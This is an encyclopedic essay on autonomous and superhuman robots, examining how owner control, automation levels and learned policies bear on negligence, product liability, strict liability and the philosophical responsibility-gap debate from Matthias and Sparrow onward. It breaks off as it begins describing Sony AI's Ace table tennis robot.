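# Superhuman autonomous robots and the gap between machine autonomy and owner control

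## What control an owner has, and what the law assumes

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts on them physically without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, delivery drones and robotic lawn mowers are examples. Engineers increasingly build such robots with deep learning, in which a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, learns its behaviour from data or practice rather than having a programmer write it out. A few of these robots are superhuman, meaning that they do better on a stated measure of a stated task than the best people or some other human benchmark. Their owners often cannot predict what the robots will do, stop them quickly enough, or change how they act. Much of the law on who pays for an injury developed around drivers, tool users and employers who could do at least some of those things.

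How well a robot performs, how autonomous it is and who controls it are separate questions. A robot might beat every human at a game and still stop when somebody presses a button. A robot vacuum cleaner may run all day in an empty house and clean badly.

### Owners, operators and two kinds of autonomy

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines robots as physical machines with sensors and with actuators such as a gripper or a turning wheel, which includes self-driving cars and planes. Few robots look like the humanoids in films. A robot's owner is the person or company it belongs to. The operator runs it when it acts, and the manufacturer makes it or supplies and updates its software. A family with a robot mower is both owner and operator, and a self-driving taxi company that writes its own software may fill all three roles. The roles for a leased delivery robot can be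 split among several firms, so a lawsuit must first establish which firm held which role.

Philosophers use "autonomy" for the capacity for self-government that makes someone a person and answerable for what they do. Roboticists use it in a weaker sense, which Müller describes as relative and gradual, in that a machine is autonomous to some degree with respect to human control. On his account, responsibility requires the strong kind, but a machine can have much of the weak kind without raising any question of its own responsibility. Wheeler argues in *Autonomy* that a fully autonomous agent would have to work out for itself how to live, and change that plan as it learned from experience. He puts self-driving cars in a milder class of systems, to which people cede a significant degree of control within some domain. For present-day robots, only this milder, technical autonomy is at issue, meaning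 the degree to which a robot chooses its actions without human direction at the time.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering document that defines the familiar levels of self-driving, avoids the word "autonomous" because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and "obey the commands of users".

### The three parts of owner control

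The SAE committee is just as wary of the word "control", because it has so many technical, legal and popular meanings that using it causes more confusion than clarity. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human authority remains. The committee advises qualifying the word carefully. For an owner, the natural way to do this is to divide control into three abilities: predicting what the robot will do, intervening in time, and changing how it behaves. With a given robot, an owner may lose one of these abilities but keep the others.

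In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver could take over the car, but Uber controlled how it was set up to behave. In March 2018 the Uber test car, travelling at 40 mph, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, the software determined that the car needed emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, when it was about 23 metres away. Uber had disabled that function to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and the system could not alert the safety driver. Police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a streamed television show. She reached for the wheel just before the impact and braked about a second later. An attentive driver might have stopped the car, but with no alert from the system, that meant watching the road constantly.

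Robotic mowers are the opposite case. The OECD's *Robotic Lawn Mowers Cause Harm to Hedgehogs, Prompting Calls for Nighttime Ban* (2026) records a campaign by Germany's Green Party after reports that the machines frequently injure or kill hedgehogs they fail to detect. An owner who has read the news can predict the harm and prevent it by not running the mower after dark, but cannot make the mower better at detecting hedgehogs. The proposed daylight-only rule governs what owners do, while the proposed mandatory software updates depend on manufacturers.

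The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that states how English law applies to new technology, defined AI in a draft as "a technology that is autonomous". The law firm CMS explains in *UKJT consultation* that this covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited ability to control the output. For liability, it helps to consider these separately, because different legal claims depend on different abilities of the owner.

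### How a learned policy differs from written rules

A conventional robot follows rules that somebody wrote, such as stopping the blades when the bumper registers contact. An engineer can find the rule in the program and say what the robot will do. A learned robot instead has a policy, a trained function that turns sensor readings into actions. The policy depends on the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, and no single number encodes a rule such as "stop for hands". Müller notes that even the programmers of such systems do not really know which patterns in the data the network has used. Engineers find out what a policy does mainly by running it.

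Many robot policies come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts θ to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Engineers choose the rewards but don't specify the behaviour directly. A mower rewarded for cutting grass and penalised for collisions may therefore learn a mowing pattern that nobody on the team expected, and the pattern may be a bad one if the penalty for crossing a border is too small.

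Practice with real blades would be slow and dangerous, so developers often run the trial and error in simulation, where many virtual copies of the robot work in parallel and faster than real time. They vary friction, lighting and weight from run to run so that the policy does not depend on one set of conditions. No simulator matches reality completely, so it is hard to know how a policy will respond to something the simulator lacked until a robot encounters it.

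After training, the developer can usually either freeze the model or let it keep learning on the owner's premises. A frozen model keeps the same parameters while the robot is in use, and its behaviour changes only when someone installs a new version. Müller's statement that the patterns a system uses change as new feedback comes in refers to models that keep learning and does not apply to frozen ones. The difference matters when someone investigates an accident. A frozen model may be hard to predict because no two scenes are exactly alike, but an investigator with the stored sensor data and the right software version can rerun it and see what it does. If the model learns in use, the version that caused the injury may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

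Freezing a model also affects who can change a mower's behavior. Mowers that learn in use come to behave differently as each adapts to its own lawn. If ten thousand mowers run the same frozen model, they share its training history and its mistakes, and whoever issues the update can change them all overnight.

### Levels of driving automation

The most developed vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine divide work is the one used for cars. SAE International's scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive in any place and conditions a typical human driver could manage. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, though at Levels 3 and 4 only within set conditions of road, weather, speed or area. Today's driverless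 taxis are Level 4, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation…* (Božović, 2026) treats Waymo's cars as the standard example.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, at all times | The system | The system |
| Who copes when something fails or the set conditions end | The driver | A person in reserve, when the system asks | The system, which brings the car to a stable stop |
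| What happens when the person asks to take over | The system disengages immediately | The system disengages immediately | The system may delay the handover |

The bottom row is directly relevant to whether an owner can intervene in time. In a tight curve, a Level 4 system may hand over control gradually because a sudden switch would be dangerous. Some Level 4 vehicles have no driving controls at all, and the passenger can only demand a stop. In these cases, designers have chosen to take away the owner's ability to interrupt, often for sensible reasons.

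Level 3 is the most demanding level for the person in the seat, who may look away from the road but must respond when the system requests it. Chesterman doubts that this works, since people who are not actively driving seldom stay alert enough to serve as a backup in an emergency. By 2019, several carmakers had announced plans to skip the level. On the SAE scale, though, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role of backup. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and no set of tests can verify it. A level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, which may differ from what anyone in the car can do. Chesterman classes the Uber car in the Tempe crash, for example, as Level 2 in theory, with a driver who behaved as if it were Level 3. Under the 2021 SAE text, a test car with a system designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a safety driver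 supervises it.

The scale also does not rank performance. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than the airport shuttles that have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades.

### The main routes to liability

Negligence relies on the defendant's ability to predict and intervene, while product liability relies on the manufacturer's ability to change the design. Strict liability in its pure form doesn't require any of these abilities.

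A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The driver of an ordinary car owes this duty to other road users, and Chesterman holds that this remains true up to Level 2. At Levels 3 and 4, the standard of care the law can expect from the "driver" falls as the manufacturer takes over the driving, and at Level 5 there may be no driver. Some duties remain even as the manufacturer takes over. Drivers in Britain are responsible for the roadworthiness of their vehicles, except for hidden defects that reasonable care would not have revealed. In a 1970 case about a truck, brake failure was a defence only if nobody could reasonably have discovered the fault. Chesterman expects a comparable duty to keep software up to date, but concedes that asking drivers to guard against hidden defects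 becomes less realistic as vehicles grow more complex.

Product liability shifts attention from the owner to the manufacturer. US law recognises three kinds of defect. A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design. A product has a design defect when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious. The design and warning tests depend on what was reasonable, although lawyers often class all three kinds as strict liability. Under those two tests, the claimant has to say what the manufacturer should have done instead.

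Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the damage and its cause, but not that the owner was careless. Germany and Japan already hold owners of ordinary vehicles strictly liable and make insurance compulsory. The owner's choice to put a risky vehicle on the road justifies this liability, even if the owner can't control what the vehicle does next.

An employer can also be liable without being at fault. If an employee wrongfully injures someone in the course of the job, the employer is liable even after choosing, training and supervising the employee well. Courts once explained this by the employer's right to direct how the employee worked, which never fitted well when a hospital employed a surgeon. But the doctrine requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and a robot cannot fill that role. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UKJT's draft starts from the premise that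 AI has no legal personality in English law, so an AI system cannot itself be liable.

Lawyers disagree about how well these routes will work, even leaving aside the statutes that now adjust some of them for AI and driverless cars. The UKJT's final statement of July 2026 concludes that English law can largely deal with AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements. The Law Commission sounded less sure in *AI and the Law* (2025), which, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, raises the possibility of "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is legally liable. That is a narrower idea than the philosophers' responsibility gap, a machine-caused harm for which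 no person can fairly be held responsible.

### The keeper of an animal

People owned animals, which perceive, move and panic on their own, long before anyone built a robot. One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. It and two others had stampeded out of their field, flattening an electric fence and a wooden one, and had run almost a mile along a minor road. Nobody learned what had frightened them. Mirvahedy sued the horses' keepers, Andrew and Susan Henley. He lost his claim that they had fenced the field badly, but his argument that they were liable even without fault reached the UK's highest court in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003).

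Under the governing statute, the Animals Act 1971, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful and did not know it was dangerous. For domesticated species, the claimant must prove three further things. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause, or likely to be severe. The danger must come from characteristics that are abnormal for the species, or normal only "at particular times or in particular circumstances", and the keeper must have known of those characteristics. Horses do bolt when badly frightened, and the Henleys knew it. *Liability for panicking horses*, in *Litigation Letter*, reports that the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two.

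Lord Nicholls gave policy arguments for both sides. Perhaps people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the loss, or perhaps such risks are part of the ordinary give and take of life. He left the choice to Parliament. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003) suggests that fairness might justify strict liability where keepers are much better placed than victims to control the risk. Keepers control exposure to the risk by deciding whether to keep the animal, where to keep it, and what fence to put around it. The Henleys had this kind of control, though they could not control what the horse did at midnight.

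Under the horse rule, liability still depends partly on what the keeper could predict. *'Reining in' Mirvahedy v Henley*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes a later judgment that requires the claimant to show that the keeper knew of the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. Robots differ from horses in that a company can change their behaviour with a software update. The keeper is the person best placed to manage a horse, but a rule that made only the keeper of a robot liable would leave out that company.

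### Two mowers and one neighbour

Suppose a woman kneeling in her own flower bed reaches across the boundary for a weed, and the robotic mower next door cuts her hand. In one version, the mower follows written rules that keep it inside a buried wire and stop its blades when its bumper registers contact. In the other, it steers by camera, using a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and then frozen. Some real mowers resemble the second. Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* describes a vision system, launched in 2026, that identifies objects on the lawn and makes the mower act according to their type.

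The neighbour may first think of suing the owner in negligence. The duty is the same in both versions, since anyone who runs blades along a shared border owes care to the people beside it. The cases differ on breach. The owner of the rule-based mower knows from the manual that it stops only on contact, and a reasonable person would not run it next to someone gardening. The owner of the learned mower has the manual's assurance that it will steer around people, and perhaps two hundred uneventful mowings to confirm it. That owner may still have been careless, for example by leaving a lens dirty, ignoring an update, or mowing at dusk against the instructions. But the better the robot performs, the harder it is to call the owner careless for trusting it.

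If the neighbour finds that the lens was dirty, she still has to prove that a clean one would have saved her hand. An expert can test the first mower by reading the rule, pressing the bumper and measuring the delay. Testing the second means running the policy on the camera images, both as recorded and as a clean lens would have shown them. Because the model is frozen, this is possible in principle if the mower stored the images, but the manufacturer is likely to have the software and the tools. Sheriff (2021) warns in *Defining Autonomy in the Context of Tort Liability* that proving causation inside a black box may be prohibitively expensive, and for a cut hand the expert could easily cost more than the damages. The UKJT's otherwise confident statement is also weakest on this point. According to the Law Gazette, it warns that gaps may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems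 make the decisions.

The neighbour should have little trouble showing that the injury was foreseeable. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and a cut is a highly foreseeable injury from a lawn mower. The owner's argument that nobody could have known the network would do that is therefore mostly irrelevant. Legal IT Insider reports the UKJT's view that developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the line, but a company that sells a lawn mower can hardly call a cut unforeseeable.

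The neighbour injured by the rule-based mower might show, in a claim against the manufacturer, that this unit had a faulty bumper or that a more sensitive one would have stopped the blades. A manufacturing claim over the learned mower's software will usually fail, because every unit carries an exact copy of the parameters the design specifies. A design claim then needs an alternative, and if that is a network with different training, the neighbour must show that it would have spared her hand without doing worse elsewhere. It is easier to argue that the mower should have had an ordinary blade guard or contact stop as well as its camera, because nobody has to examine the network. A failure-to-warn claim is difficult at first, as the manufacturer may not know which scenes cause the policy to fail. After a few reports of cut hands it does know, and it also knows that every mower it has sold with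 that model has the same problem.

English law has no rule for garden machines like the one it has for tigers. Under such a rule, the owner of either version of the mower would have to pay once the neighbour proved whose mower it was and what it did to her. A rule like the one for horses would treat the two versions differently, because it depends on what the owner knew. Failing to recognise a gloved hand among leaves is a dangerous characteristic that appears only in particular circumstances, and the owner of a mower that had learned its behaviour would seldom know of it until someone else had been hurt.

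The neighbour has one last route to a claim if a gardening firm runs the mower. If one of the firm's gardeners carelessly cut her hand with a hedge trimmer, the firm would be liable however careful it had been itself. If the mower injures her instead, she has to find a human mistake, such as an employee laying the boundary wire in the wrong place. The learned mower needs less setting up, so there are fewer such mistakes to find. Some duties are non-delegable, which means that a firm must ensure care is taken whoever or whatever does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final UKJT statement expands on how these duties apply to AI. But courts mostly confine them to special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patients, and an injured neighbour would rarely qualify.

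## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

The neighbour with the cut hand may struggle to prove who was careless. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias raised a more basic worry, that some machines may do harm for which nobody deserves the blame, however good the evidence. His article gave the debate its name, and most later writers either build on his argument or try to refute it.

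### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers hand control to the operator by supplying a manual that sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operators with less control bear less responsibility, and sometimes nobody bears any. In his example, a NASA technician steers a Mars vehicle from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is at fault, and society absorbs the cost.

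With learning machines, Matthias thinks, such cases stop being rare accidents. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. A person has enough control only if they can predict what the machine will do and choose how to act on that basis.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while in use.
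4. So neither of them has enough control over such a machine.
5. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

A responsibility gap follows only if we also assume that the machine cannot be held responsible and that nobody else was in control.

Most of the article defends the claim about prediction. An engineer can find and correct the faulty line in a conventional program, but a neural network has no such line. Reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, also removes the boundary between training and use, so the network changes even while people are checking it. Because the network learns by trial and error, its designers have to permit some errors. The programmer changes from a coder to a "creator of software organisms", and part of the control passes to the machine's learning environment.

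He gives four examples. A second Mars vehicle remembers what difficult ground looks like and picks its own route. When it drives into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can say that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. A system for reading biopsy images, meant for places with no senior pathologist, almost never misses a cancer but raises more false alarms, and one frightens a healthy patient. An imagined advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO discovers that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child.

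These examples do not support the argument equally well. Everyone knows the cancer system's weakness before using it, so the difficulty in that case has little to do with prediction. In the dog example, Matthias only asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody should answer for the injury.

He says society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He considers giving them up unrealistic, because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs. He does not expect human supervisors to help either. The machines would be unnecessary if an expert could stand beside each one, and no human can keep up with the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

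One practical answer is to keep a person in the loop anyway. Porter, Ryan, Morgan and colleagues discuss this remedy in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025) and warn that the nearest human operator may then unfairly take the blame for failures of a system that he or she barely knew or controlled. The inattentive safety driver in the Tempe crash was partly in that position.

### Sparrow's killer robots

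*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) recommends, for war, the option that Matthias dismisses. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin.

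The commanding officer is the obvious person to hold responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because the officer accepted that risk in deciding to fire. Sparrow allows that the same reasoning may apply to autonomous weapons if "autonomous" means only that they are sometimes unpredictable. But smart weapons are meant to choose their own targets, and the more a weapon's choice is truly its own, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

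Programmers are responsible if they were negligent. If they were not, and they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the army took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow suggests that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

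Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered, and in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon that existed or was planned at the time came close to being able to suffer in this way. A machine that could would be a moral person, so using it in place of soldiers would still mean sending a person to die.

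Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but cannot be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the punishment.

Sparrow's conclusion that nobody is responsible applies only to machines that act, in some real sense, on ends of their own. He says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone whose trained policy occasionally steers it to the wrong place does not obviously act on ends of its own, and its commander seems to be in much the same position as an officer who orders artillery fire.

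Other philosophers accept that somebody must answer for deaths in war. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, locates responsibility in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the robots do. A volunteer has little reason to call this unfair, which partly answers Sparrow's worry about the officer. A general can volunteer to explain, resign or accept a penalty, but it is doubtful that volunteering makes anyone blameworthy.

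### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four things that people expect from those who build and use machines, any of which may be missing.

A culpability gap arises when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. One example is a crash by an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The car might have a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and another company that developed the learning component. It might also use data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license the drivers.

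In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. A surgeon whose robot had chosen where to cut would have the same difficulty.

A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give citizens the explanation they owe them. Suppose a police force patrols a park with drones that decide whom to follow, and the private contractor that supplies the software refuses to disclose how it works. If the drones kept following the same teenagers, the police chief could tell the city council very little about why.

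Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in active responsibility can arise when soldiers know that international law limits the use of a new AI-based weapon but still break the law, because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors. A gap also arises when a manager believes that a product's side effects are somebody else's business.

Matthias described only the culpability gap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created it. Companies and bureaucracies have long caused harm to which many people contributed a little but nobody contributed enough to deserve the blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems can be reduced to this problem and to questions about collective agency. That seems right for a driverless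 car with a dozen suppliers. But a hobbyist who builds and trains a robot alone has nobody else to share the blame with, so Matthias's question about prediction still needs an answer.

### Predicting the act or knowing the risk

"Prediction" could mean foreseeing the particular act, such as this gallop into this child, or knowing what sort of harm the machine may do and roughly how often. If responsibility required foreseeing the particular act, few people would be responsible for anything risky. Sparrow's artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land, and nobody excuses him for that reason.

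Matthias anticipated the objection in a footnote, where he admits that people can predict learning machines statistically. For example, 97% of lifts might operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He sets this aside because a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people are routinely responsible for taking risks without such a guarantee. Matthias comes close to conceding this in two other footnotes. In one, he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. In the other, he says society as a whole decides to use the cancer system, expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks. In both cases, people make a decision knowing the risk, and one can ask whether they decided well.

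Sony may not have been able to foresee the gallop, but anyone could have foreseen that a machine that moves around an apartment and alters its own gait might run into a child. The company could have capped the machine's speed and still let it learn how to walk. *Are Programmers in or ‘out of’ Control?* (Bo, 2022) makes a similar argument about criminal law, assigning responsibility to programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars who could foresee the risk of a crime.

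*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander had control, and can be to blame, because he or she could choose whether to activate the weapon. But choosing to switch a machine on gives control over whether it acts, not over how it acts. By the paper's reasoning, parents who chose to have children would be responsible for everything those children did as adults. The commander's responsibility should depend on what he or she knew, or ought to have known, about the weapon when activating it.

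Matthias still has a good reply. Suppose Sony tested the dog thoroughly, capped its speed and warned the parents, the parents kept watch, and the dog hurt the child anyway. Everyone took a reasonable risk, so nobody can be blamed for carelessness. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, accept that such gaps exist but do not find them troubling, since bridges and buildings also sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. They see no moral problem in the remaining accidents if a technology's designers have reduced its risks as far as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. Treating knowledge of the risk as enough for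 responsibility therefore narrows the gap, but how much depends on a standard of care that is still unsettled.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be morally answerable for a harm even if they took every care. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. If the lorry drives itself, he thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are answerable, potentially including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

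Kiener addresses part of Matthias's original argument, even though answering for a harm can mean no more than explaining oneself or apologising. Matthias himself says that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, but Kiener does not identify anyone for the victim's family to resent.

### When the model is frozen

Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps changing in use, since it may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. If a robot's model is frozen, the manufacturer can test that version in thousands of simulated scenes, count the failures and refuse to release it if there are too many.

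The manufacturer still cannot predict what the robot will do in every street or garden. Matthias also called networks whose training had finished black boxes, because people can learn what is in them only by experiment. So the claim about prediction still holds for frozen models, in a weaker form. But engineers also use experiments to learn how often many ordinary products fail, and they remain responsible for those products. The manufacturer of a frozen model can also correct errors between versions, whereas Matthias's designer has to tolerate them so that the machine can go on learning.

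Responsibility can also change over time because manufacturers can update their robots. The first injury of an unexpected kind may be nobody's fault, but once the manufacturer has heard about it, leaving the same version running is the manufacturer's decision.

The manufacturer's control over a robot is limited, even when it can update the policy. Retraining a mower to recognise gloved hands might make it worse at recognising bare feet, and no set of tests covers everything, so a defender of Matthias could say that an update is another experiment. But the manufacturer still has far more control than the technician had over the vehicle on Mars. The owner, who can neither inspect the policy nor retrain it, is closer to the technician's position. For a frozen robot, then, much of the responsibility the owner loses can pass to the manufacturer.

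Matthias also expected that practically useful machines would have to learn during operation. Developers can now instead collect data from robots in use, train a new version elsewhere and test it before installing it. A company that lets its robots keep learning among the public has chosen the less controllable design. It can be responsible for that choice even if it could not foresee everything the robots would learn.

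*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), on the grounds that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. Complete control is too strict a standard, because Matthias requires only sufficient control for responsibility, and nobody has complete control of a horse or a lorry either.

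The phrase "responsibility gap" may be too broad. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Frozen robots seem to raise two separate problems. Investigators may be unable to find out whose mistake caused an injury, and the person who answers for it may not be the one who could have changed the robot.

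### Blame and compensation

Matthias deals with moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concludes that manufacturers and operators can fairly bear neither. But his Mars vehicle example suggests that someone can be liable without being morally responsible. Nobody was to blame for losing the vehicle, but somebody had to pay for it, and he notes that societies spread such losses through taxes and insurance. Blame depends on what a person intended, knew or could control, but there can be other good reasons to make a company pay. For example, it may profit from the machine or be able to insure against the loss more cheaply than the victim.

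*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that lists a culpability gap and a compensation gap separately. Whether a culpability gap leads to a compensation gap depends on the law. If nobody was careless, the victim has no claim in negligence but may still receive money under strict liability or from a public compensation fund. A victim may also get nothing even though someone is plainly at fault, such as an owner who ignored a recall notice and has neither insurance nor savings.

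Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will settle the whole problem. They argue that designers and operators have less reason to strive for safety if they can always excuse themselves, and that victims also want someone to condemn the wrong done to them. I think the point about incentives is weaker, since a manufacturer that pays for every injury has a strong reason to prevent injuries whether or not anyone blames it. Paying victims does less to meet their wish for condemnation. Danaher had earlier described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his concern that this may lead to scapegoating.

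How serious the responsibility gap is depends partly on what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If those attitudes are central to responsibility, no insurance scheme can close the gap.

### A shift, or a gap worth having

The criminal-law scholar Monika Simmler sees a shift of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias describes. In December 2018, 799 students at a Swiss university read about a derailed train, a parked car that blocked a fire exit, a fatal triage mistake in a hospital and an insulting customer-service chat. The descriptions varied in how much of the work a machine had taken over, and the students marked everyone they considered criminally responsible. When the machine only assisted, 80.5% marked the human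 user. When it had taken over the work, this fell to 26.8%, and almost half marked the software company. The share who held nobody responsible was highest when the machine could also learn, at only 12.2%. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites similar evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI.

The results show whom people want to blame, but Matthias asked whom it is fair to blame. In the highly automated version of the train case, the autopilot was incorrectly programmed, which gave the students an obvious culprit. Elsewhere they blamed people and companies even though the descriptions mentioned no mistakes by them. As Matthias would have expected, fewer students marked the programmer when the machine could learn (14.4%) than when it was just as automated but did not learn (23%). Courts could not convict many of the companies that the students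 chose, because Swiss law allows corporate criminal liability only within narrow limits.

Lifts, one of Matthias's own examples, had human operators about a hundred years ago. According to AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility*, when automatic machinery replaced those operators, nobody complained of a responsibility gap, and accountability moved to other people. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the automatic lifts followed fixed instructions, so their manufacturers could predict their behaviour in a way that Matthias says is impossible for lifts that learn.

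Others think existing liability law is adequate, as the UKJT largely does for England. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), Sebastiano Panichella, who develops safety tests for robots and drones, divides responsibility in the usual way, with users responsible for misuse and manufacturers for poor design or technical faults. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds that a business deploying AI typically has decisive control and cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. These principles probably cover most accidents. They are less help when a well-designed robot hurts someone during proper use, which is the case Matthias's argument depends on. A family with a robot mower also has much less control than a business that configures its own AI.

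Daniel Tigard, another critic whom Danaher discusses, denies that anything is missing even then. He argues that if no human is responsible and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch in the amount of responsibility that people can attribute. On that definition, a gap can exist even if nobody can fill it.

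Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that every option leaves a moral stain. A doctor with two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, may have the time and resources to save only one. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person puts the burden on them. Using a machine instead can reduce the psychological and moral burden, but only if people accept that nobody is then responsible for the outcome.

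Danaher makes this claim only for some cases, and it fits few robot accidents. A driverless car faces a tragic choice if it can avoid one group of pedestrians only by hitting another. But if its designers settled in advance which group it should hit, they made that choice themselves. Danaher also concedes that some machines make tragic choices more burdensome. The mower that cut the neighbour's hand faced no dilemma, since it only had to stop its blades. A legal scholar reviewing the article for Jotwell notes that Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. Even where a gap in blame is welcome, it does not justify leaving an injured person without compensation.

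## Ace, the table tennis robot that beats professionals

Ace is a robot arm that plays competitive table tennis. Sony AI, a research company that Sony founded in 2020, developed Ace over five years. In spring 2026, Ace beat most of the professionals who played it. Ace finishes each stroke before anyone could approve it, so it is a good test of Matthias's claim that people lose control of machines they cannot predict. Sony AI owns, operates and manufactures Ace, which makes it easier to see what kind of control remains without having to ask which company has it.

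### How Ace plays a shot

Nine ordinary cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, and software finds the ball by its colour and shape. It combines several views to calculate the ball's position in three dimensions. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution as 3 millimetres. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* puts the delay of the whole perception system at 10.2 milliseconds.

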